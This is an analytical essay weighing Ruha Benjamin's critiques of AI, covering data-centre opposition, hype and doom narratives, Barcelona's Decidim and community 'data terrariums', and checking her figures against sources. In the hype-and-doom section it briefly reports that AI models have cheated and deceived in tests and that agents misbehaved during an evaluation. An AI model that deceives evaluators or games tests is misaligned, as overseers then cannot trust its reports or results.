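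In Washington in May 2026, Benjamin extended this argument to children. According to Hendrix's transcript, she described a colleague in Texas whose children's public school had decided to become an "AI school". The colleague visited and found pupils behind screens for most of the day, then found much the same at other schools she toured. Benjamin said that public pressure had just stopped a similar plan in New York, and she presented these schools as experiments on children. The colleague's failure to find an alternative shows why Benjamin thinks individual choice is a weak safeguard, though one parent's tour can't establish how common such schools are or how much their pupils learn.

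### Data centres

Benjamin said in Washington that she was heartened by the campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. She said the campaigns cut across race and class, with rural white and urban Black communities objecting to the same environmental and economic harms. She called the companies' promise that the sites would create many jobs "a lie". That is fair for permanent jobs, which are few for the money invested, but building a data centre can employ a large workforce for a year or more.

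She also mocked a Google programme that hired artists to paint murals on its data centres, which she saw as a superficial change. She noted that public bodies build data centres too. Before a visit to Michigan, she had learned that the University of Michigan was planning one with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, despite local opposition.

Two of her factual claims in that discussion can be checked. The first was that two out of three data centres that communities had challenged "have been stopped or delayed", a figure she repeated at the Parker Lecture in September. It matches a count that Fortune (2026) reported in January from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The group found that 20 proposals worth $98 billion, two-thirds of those it was tracking, were blocked or delayed between April and June 2025.

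The figure is real, but it covers about 30 projects over three months and was more than a year old when she used it in September. It also combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still open. The newer count in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) is much larger, with at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That supports her view that the opposition is effective and growing, but confirming the ratio would also require the number of contested projects that went ahead on schedule.

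It is also hard to say how much the protesters achieved by themselves. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a developer had given up on a 250-megawatt facility and blamed changes to zoning rules. Residents had already protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings about water, air quality and their bills. Officials may have changed the rules because of the protests, or for other reasons.

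Her second claim was that Microsoft had recently listed community opposition as a "liability". Microsoft's securities filing of October 2025 listed community opposition and local moratoriums as risks, among the things that might delay its building plans. Companies disclose many such risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Benjamin went too far when she concluded that "people power is an operational cost". People in the property business do take the problem seriously. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead data-centre work at the property firm JLL, told Fortune that opponents had gone door to door or put up signs over seven or eight of his recent deals.

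Benjamin thinks data centres attract so much anger because they give wider anxieties about technology a physical form. A survey reported by Fortune (2026) supports her view. It found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents can't be reacting to noise or traffic next door. The biggest American technology companies plan a record $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centres, according to the same article. Opposition campaigns have slowed many projects but have not so far stopped the expansion.

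### Are hype and doom one sales pitch?

In the first Tanner lecture, Benjamin applied her argument about the two stories to warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. She said that if "AI evangelists" can persuade the public that AGI is possible, imminent and dangerous, people may feel they have to entrust their fate to the evangelists. The Nerd Reich quotes her conclusion that hype and doom are "two sides of the same Bitcoin". In the 2024 essay, she had written that AI safety teams and initiatives were multiplying partly "to hoard power and resources".

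Some companies do fit this description. If a firm says AI is extremely dangerous and that careful people like its own staff should therefore build it first, it is using the danger as a reason to trust the firm. Benjamin also told her Washington audience that technology companies were laying off engineers while paying six-figure salaries to communications staff. She took this as a sign of how much the companies need the public to believe their stories.

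But a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. Whether advanced AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and how well anyone can control them.

Many of the people who give these warnings also want the opposite of what her theory predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, want governments to stop companies from building it. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses them of using talk of safety to hide a plan to transform humanity. The article makes a better point when it turns to Yudkowsky's record, which includes a prediction that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, because failed forecasts are a reason to doubt him whatever his motives.

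In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, organised a public statement against Anthropic. Critics often say the company warns about powerful AI while racing to build it. Benjamin makes nearly the same accusation of duplicity, but here it comes from people who take the danger seriously and evidently don't trust Anthropic to handle it.

The part of her claim about hype is also doubtful. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked the proofs. Companies still exaggerate particular products, but it is no longer plausible that AI's capabilities are mainly marketing. AI systems also do not always act as their makers intend. Models have cheated and deceived in tests, and in August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a test.

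Benjamin also worries that "mundane forms of harm can get lost" when everyone is focused on AI hype and doom, as she told Hesselbein. Her examples were homelessness and having to pay for health care, which she said people have come to accept as normal. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a narrower version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only concern about AI, not whether talk of catastrophe draws money or lawmakers' time away from housing and health care.

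Benjamin's best answer doesn't require her to deny any of this. A company built the agents that misbehave in a test, and chose to run the test. According to the organiser's summary, her central argument at the Parker Lecture was that people and companies are responsible for the harms of AI, not the technology itself. That holds whether the harm is a wrongful arrest or something much worse. Executives may object that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on. But then the obstacle is competition between firms and between countries, which governments can regulate or negotiate over, as they have with other dangerous technologies.

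She also has an answer to the proofs. In the 2024 interview with Hendrix, she refused to call a development innovative if it makes social problems worse, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Her plainer claim, that innovation is not the same as social progress, is easier to defend. The mathematician who assured her in 2016 that AI would eventually show people how to deal with racism and inequality was right to expect great things of the technology, but a computer can't check who ought to get a place in a hospital programme the way it can check a proof.

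Benjamin gave Hendrix an example of how much such choices matter. Researchers developing an AI system to predict patients' pain knew that doctors often underestimate the pain of Black patients, so they trained the system on patients' own reports instead of doctors' records. According to Benjamin, its predictions were more accurate and less biased.

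## What does she want instead, and how far has it been tried?

Benjamin approves of repairs like training a pain-prediction system on patients' own reports, but she wants more. According to the Harvard Gazette, she asked in her Tanner Lectures what would happen if people stopped trying to make such systems "a little less harmful" and tried to "completely reimagine them". She had in mind a world without borders, policing or surveillance.

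### What she means by imagination

Benjamin uses "imagination" to mean something shared that can do great damage, whereas most people think of it as private and pleasant. In the 2024 interview with Hendrix, she insisted that it is "not a straightforward good". She thinks laws and institutions rest on somebody's picture of how society should work, and that this picture is hardest to challenge when nobody notices it.

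Hesselbein asked Benjamin whether society was in a crisis of imagination. She told him that imagination runs along a spectrum from eugenic visions to liberatory ones, and that only the liberatory kind was in crisis, because "deadly fantasies" were doing very well. By liberatory imagination she means people working out together what fairer institutions and tools would look like.

Benjamin says the work has to be collective because individuals can't easily see what they take for granted. In a live interview about *Viral Justice* for the podcast How To Citizen in September 2022, she said that people in a group can see "the edges of our own imagination", including old ideas about superior and inferior kinds of human being that they have absorbed without noticing.

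She also wants people to decide what should become unthinkable. Genocide was the extreme example she gave Hesselbein, but she also meant everyday harms such as homelessness. In a Colorado lecture described by Arney (2024), Benjamin talked about park benches she had noticed near San Francisco, with armrests that are comfortable for someone sitting but stop anyone from lying down. A city that found it unthinkable for people to have to sleep outdoors would have no reason to install benches designed to prevent it.

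Benjamin turned the idea into an exercise at Spelman College in Atlanta, where she had been a student. As she read out statements, one side of the room shouted "Get real" and the other "Be bold". One student told Word In Black that racism sometimes felt like "a big inevitability" and that exercises like this would help her heal. Her comment is evidence that the method can lift people's spirits, which Benjamin considers part of the job, but not that they go on to change anything.

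### Ustopia, abundance and ancestors

Benjamin borrows the word "ustopia" from the novelist Margaret Atwood, who combined "utopia" and "dystopia" because she thought each contained a hidden version of the other. Benjamin stresses the "us". In her TED talk, she said ustopias are "what we create together when we're wide awake". People in them still have tensions, but everyone has what they need to thrive.

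She sometimes uses the word as a description, meaning the future will be as "loathsome or loving" as the people who make it, and sometimes as a goal. A future run by a few billionaires would fit the description, since people would have made it, but it would be the opposite of the goal. The description is her answer to technological determinism and is hard to dispute, but the goal needs a separate argument about what people owe one another.

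Benjamin offers "abundant imagination" as an alternative reading of "AI", and the phrase appears in the title of the second Tanner lecture, to which the poet Tracy K. Smith responded. According to the Mahindra Humanities Center, Benjamin started from the idea that white supremacy, capitalism and eugenics all came out of human imagination, so fighting them requires people to imagine something else. She had used almost the same title in Sydney two months earlier. The Power Institute's *Dystopia, Utopia, or … UStopia?* (2025) describes how the publisher of her latest book first gave it a cover made with an AI image generator. Artists were already fighting the companies behind such tools over the use of their work, and Benjamin later commissioned a new cover.

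In Singapore she said that abundant imagination requires people to "unplug" from systems that spread "false notions of hierarchy and scarcity" and, at the same time, to protect their imagination from those who want to demoralise them. Ong reports that she admitted this was easier said than done and suggested starting with education.

Some scarcity is real, though. The hospital whose algorithm favoured white patients had limited places in its care programme, and a nurse can only see so many people in a day. Benjamin's case is stronger for shortages that people deliberately create. She told Hendrix in 2024 that Jackson, Mississippi, suffered from "organized scarcity" because the state was trying to cut the city off from resources. She admired Cooperation Jackson, a network of local projects that includes farming, housing, recycling and a technology workshop.

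Benjamin's other reading of "AI" is ancestral intelligence, the knowledge passed down in communities that have survived earlier catastrophes. She told Hendrix that people dismiss it as "mere tradition" because of the race, class or religion of those who hold it. In Washington in 2026 she said that many communities had already lived through "the ends of their world" and could teach others how to cope with environmental and political crises. Inherited knowledge can be wrong, and some traditions are cruel. Benjamin allows for this. She told Hesselbein that looking back should also help people identify "what we don't want to continue".

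### How a proposal becomes policy in Barcelona

Benjamin's most developed example of people shaping their future together is Decidim, which means "we decide" in Catalan. Barcelona's council introduced this free software in 2016 to help draw up its action plan for the next few years. Residents posted proposals on the site or made them at neighbourhood meetings, and others commented on them or registered their support. The council then accepted or rejected each proposal and gave a reason. Accepted proposals fed into the plan's actions, and residents could follow each action's progress online.

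At TED, Benjamin said that over 40,000 residents had submitted proposals, that about 70 percent of the government's action plan came directly from them, and that more than 80 other cities had used the software.

She gave the right number of residents but misdescribed what they did. About 40,000 people in a city of 1.6 million took part in the 2016 process, and they produced roughly 11,000 proposals. Most participants discussed or supported other people's ideas.

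The 70 percent figure came from the city government, whose chief technology officer at the time, Francesca Bria, often used it. It doesn't mean residents wrote 70 percent of the city's policy, because the council chose which proposals to accept, and residents often ask for things a council already plans to do, such as cycle lanes. To measure residents' influence, researchers would have to find out which actions the city would have left out if nobody had proposed them.

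Independent research gives reasons for caution. *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), by Joan Font and colleagues, followed proposals from earlier participation schemes in Spanish towns and found that local governments were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap and didn't challenge existing policy. *Democratic Disruption or Continuity?* (2022), by Rosa Borge, Joan Balcells and Albert Padró-Solanet, found that Catalan councils that had adopted Decidim cared more about transparency and collecting proposals than about public deliberation or handing over decisions.

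A study of the Barcelona discussions is more encouraging. Pablo Aragón and colleagues found in 2017 that comments opposing a proposal were the most likely to start a conversation, so people were using the site to argue with each other as well as to make suggestions.

Benjamin chose an awkward policy to illustrate Decidim. She said that Barcelona's "Superblocks" scheme had closed 12 city districts to through traffic, but the city has only ten districts, and a superblock is much smaller, typically nine city blocks. The idea of superblocks dates from the 1980s. When the council created one in the Poblenou neighbourhood in 2016, some residents protested that it had not consulted them properly.

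Barcelona has since used Decidim to give residents real power over some decisions, though on a small scale. In 2021 they voted on how to spend €30 million on local projects, equal to about 1 percent of one year's city budget.

Benjamin's figure for other cities using Decidim is now too low. Hundreds of organisations have used it. New York City ran a similar vote on public spending with it, and the European Union used it for a large consultation in 2021 and 2022. Its spread shows that public bodies can run an online forum without depending on a large technology company, though how much power residents get still depends on the politicians in charge.

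### Watching landlords and bankers

In Washington, Benjamin recommended two projects that collect data about powerful people. The first is the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, which activists started in San Francisco in 2013. Landlords often own each building through a separate company, so tenants may not know that the same person has evicted people elsewhere. One of the project's tools, Evictorbook, links property and eviction records to show this. Benjamin told Hendrix that housing campaigners could use such technology to identify landlords who break the law.

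This reverses tenant screening, in which landlords buy reports on people who want to rent from them. A landlord who dislikes a report can pick another applicant, but a tenant who finds out that her landlord has a long record of evictions still needs a lawyer or another flat she can afford. The information is most useful to tenants who are already organised and can bring a case or a campaign together.

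The second project, the White Collar Crime Early Warning System, is a satire that The New Inquiry magazine published in 2017. Its makers trained a program on records of financial misconduct and produced a map that warns users when they enter a risky area, such as Manhattan's financial district.

The joke makes a serious point about predictive policing. A banker might protest that working on a street where others have committed fraud doesn't make her a suspect, and a teenager in South Central Los Angeles could say the same about burglary. The map can't show how accurate police software is, but it does show that the software's buyers have already chosen which crimes to predict.

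### The $10,000 data centre

Benjamin proposes the "data terrarium", a small, community-owned data centre built from discarded chips, as an alternative to the giant data centres that many communities are fighting. She credited the idea to Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, and his team. She told the Washington audience that terrariums "cost about $10,000", compared with the billions that companies are spending.

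The price comes from Fox's (2025) funding application, *Sovereign AI and Sustainable Computation for Indigenous Communities*. He planned to reuse graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) that their owners had replaced with newer models. Each unit would run on renewable power and cost "under $10,000". He asked his university for $10,000 in total, including $4,000 for hardware and software, and aimed to set up at least two units within 12 months. Benjamin therefore presented the designer's target as an actual cost.

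Fox's team has consistently written about terrariums as something still to come. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty, Circular Systems, and Solarpunk Solutions for a Sustainable Future* (Alipio, García-Colón and colleagues, 2024) states that a Native research group on the Cheyenne River Reservation "would be the first demonstration". Fox's *AI data centers are the new plantations unless we build them differently* (2026), from the same month as Benjamin's Washington talk, still describes what such computing "would be". None of these documents reports a terrarium in operation.

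Her comparison with billions of dollars is also misleading, because the machines do different jobs. A big data centre can train the largest AI models or serve millions of people at once. Fox proposed "Little Language Models", small systems for particular tasks in health care, education and the preservation of languages. It would be fairer to compare the cost of doing the same task on each, including repairs, staff and electricity. Older chips usually need more electricity for the same work.

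Some work does suit a small AI system, however. In early 2025 about 1,200 people recorded 413 hours of Hawaiian phrases in an app, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025). Developers are using the recordings for transcription and voice control in Hawaiian. Fox argued that Native Hawaiians should also store such data themselves, on Indigenous land.

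The terrarium is also the clearest case of ancestral intelligence applied to computing. Hawaiians traditionally divided their islands into strips running from the mountains to the sea, and reused waste within each strip. Food scraps fed the fish, the fish ponds enriched the soil, and the soil grew food. Alipio and colleagues want to reuse a data centre's waste heat in the same way, and suggest piping it to a neighbouring gym or to the dryers in a hair salon. The principle is sound, since some Nordic cities already warm homes with heat from data centres, although engineers there came to the idea in a different way.

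### Drug trials and guardrails

Benjamin's main policy proposal is to test systems before release. She pointed out in Washington that governments don't let new drugs circulate and wait to see "what harm gets done" before adjusting them. She said fights over individual technologies were important, but she wanted stronger protections in place beforehand, especially for children.

Requiring a check before sale is practical for a system with one purpose. Before a company could sell an algorithm for choosing patients, it would have to run the kind of check that Obermeyer and colleagues made after hospitals had started using the software.

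It's harder with a chatbot, which people may use for both homework and medical advice, and which its maker may change several times a year. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a medicine, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval and sometimes withdraw them. A system modelled on drug regulation would still involve some of the later corrections that Benjamin compares to whack-a-mole. It could also delay useful products, as drug trials do.

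Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who shared the stage with Benjamin, argued for what she called guardrails. She wanted federal standards that protect civil rights and workers, a ban on uses such as domestic mass surveillance, and freedom for states to pass their own laws. She saw a "middle ground" between technology saving people and ruining them, in which people get useful technology without losing their jobs or rights. She considered some people inside technology companies allies.

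Benjamin replied that guardrails are protections against "technologies other people have created". She wanted investment in tools that communities imagine and own. According to The Student Life, she had made a similar case at Harvey Mudd College, saying that the response to AI should not come only from the top down and calling for "consentful" technology, which asks people's permission before storing or sharing their data.

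The two women disagree less than this suggests. Montoya-Boyer mentioned that Benjamin's keynote had given "a shout-out" to the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024. The bill would be a federal guardrail that includes testing before release. It would require independent checks for discrimination before companies use algorithms in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care, and further assessments afterwards.

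They differ more clearly over the tools Benjamin favours. She said community-owned technologies "don't need the same kinds of guardrails" because they have different values built in. This contradicts her view that good intentions don't prevent discriminatory design. A tenants' database could accuse the wrong landlord, and genetic data stored in a terrarium could leak. Community ownership gives people more say when something goes wrong, but someone still has to check these tools for problems.

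### Who pays, and who decides?

Most of these projects are tiny compared with the companies they are meant to replace. Benjamin has heard this objection and doesn't think small projects have to wait for large reforms. On *How To Citizen* she praised Ron Finley, who began growing food on the strip of land beside a Los Angeles street. The city cited him, neighbours organised in his support, and by her count there were more than 20 such gardens. She said she was "definitely advocating for big structural policy changes", but "not waiting for that either". She told Hendrix in 2024 that what people learn in local projects should "trickle up" into planning and policy.

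That is a good reason to start small, but gardens don't show how a project grows to the size of a city. Her best example on that scale is the Seattle Solidarity Budget, a coalition of more than 200 organisations that campaigned to move public money from policing to services such as housing and health care. It also comes closest to answering who pays. Seattle's police budget fell in 2021, partly because the city moved some staff to other departments, but it later rose above its 2020 level. When the podcast's host asked how the group was handling the backlash, Benjamin said she couldn't speak to Seattle specifically. She disputed the idea that more policing reduces crime, though much of the research on police numbers contradicts her.

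Money is a problem for the terrariums too. Fox's largest listed grant for reusing old chips, $125,000, came from the Schmidt Family Foundation, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy. A technology fortune is therefore helping to pay for an alternative to the technology industry, though that doesn't make the work less valuable. Benjamin has criticised this kind of dependence on the generosity of the rich.

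In 2024 Hendrix asked Benjamin what chance other visions had when large companies and the government seemed to have made a deal about the future. She admitted that the situation "seems very daunting" if people look only at national politics. She then described activists she had met at a gathering called Take Back Tech, and urged listeners to join or fund such groups. "Whatever you water grows," she said, quoting her grandmother. This is reasonable advice for individuals deciding where to give time or money, but it leaves open how these groups could outspend or outvote their opponents.

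Community tools also don't restrain large companies by themselves. Benjamin told Hesselbein that in the long run people should leave commercial platforms altogether, and pointed to hundreds of cooperative projects owned by workers or users. But a person who leaves a social network loses touch with the people who stay, and a cooperative can't stop a police department from buying face-scanning software.

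Benjamin answers that such projects prepare people for political fights. In Detroit, a local group runs events called DiscoTechs, short for "Discovering Technology", where children and elderly people open up computers and learn how they work. She said people do this before going to the city council to oppose Project Green Light, a network of cameras that lets police watch live video from shops and other businesses.

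Detroit's record partly supports her view. After protests in 2019, the city's police oversight board banned facial recognition on live video and limited it to serious crimes, but the council renewed the software contract the following year. The ban on arrests based on a match alone came later, with the Williams settlement. Local campaigning may have made the city more willing to settle, but it took a court case to make that ban enforceable.
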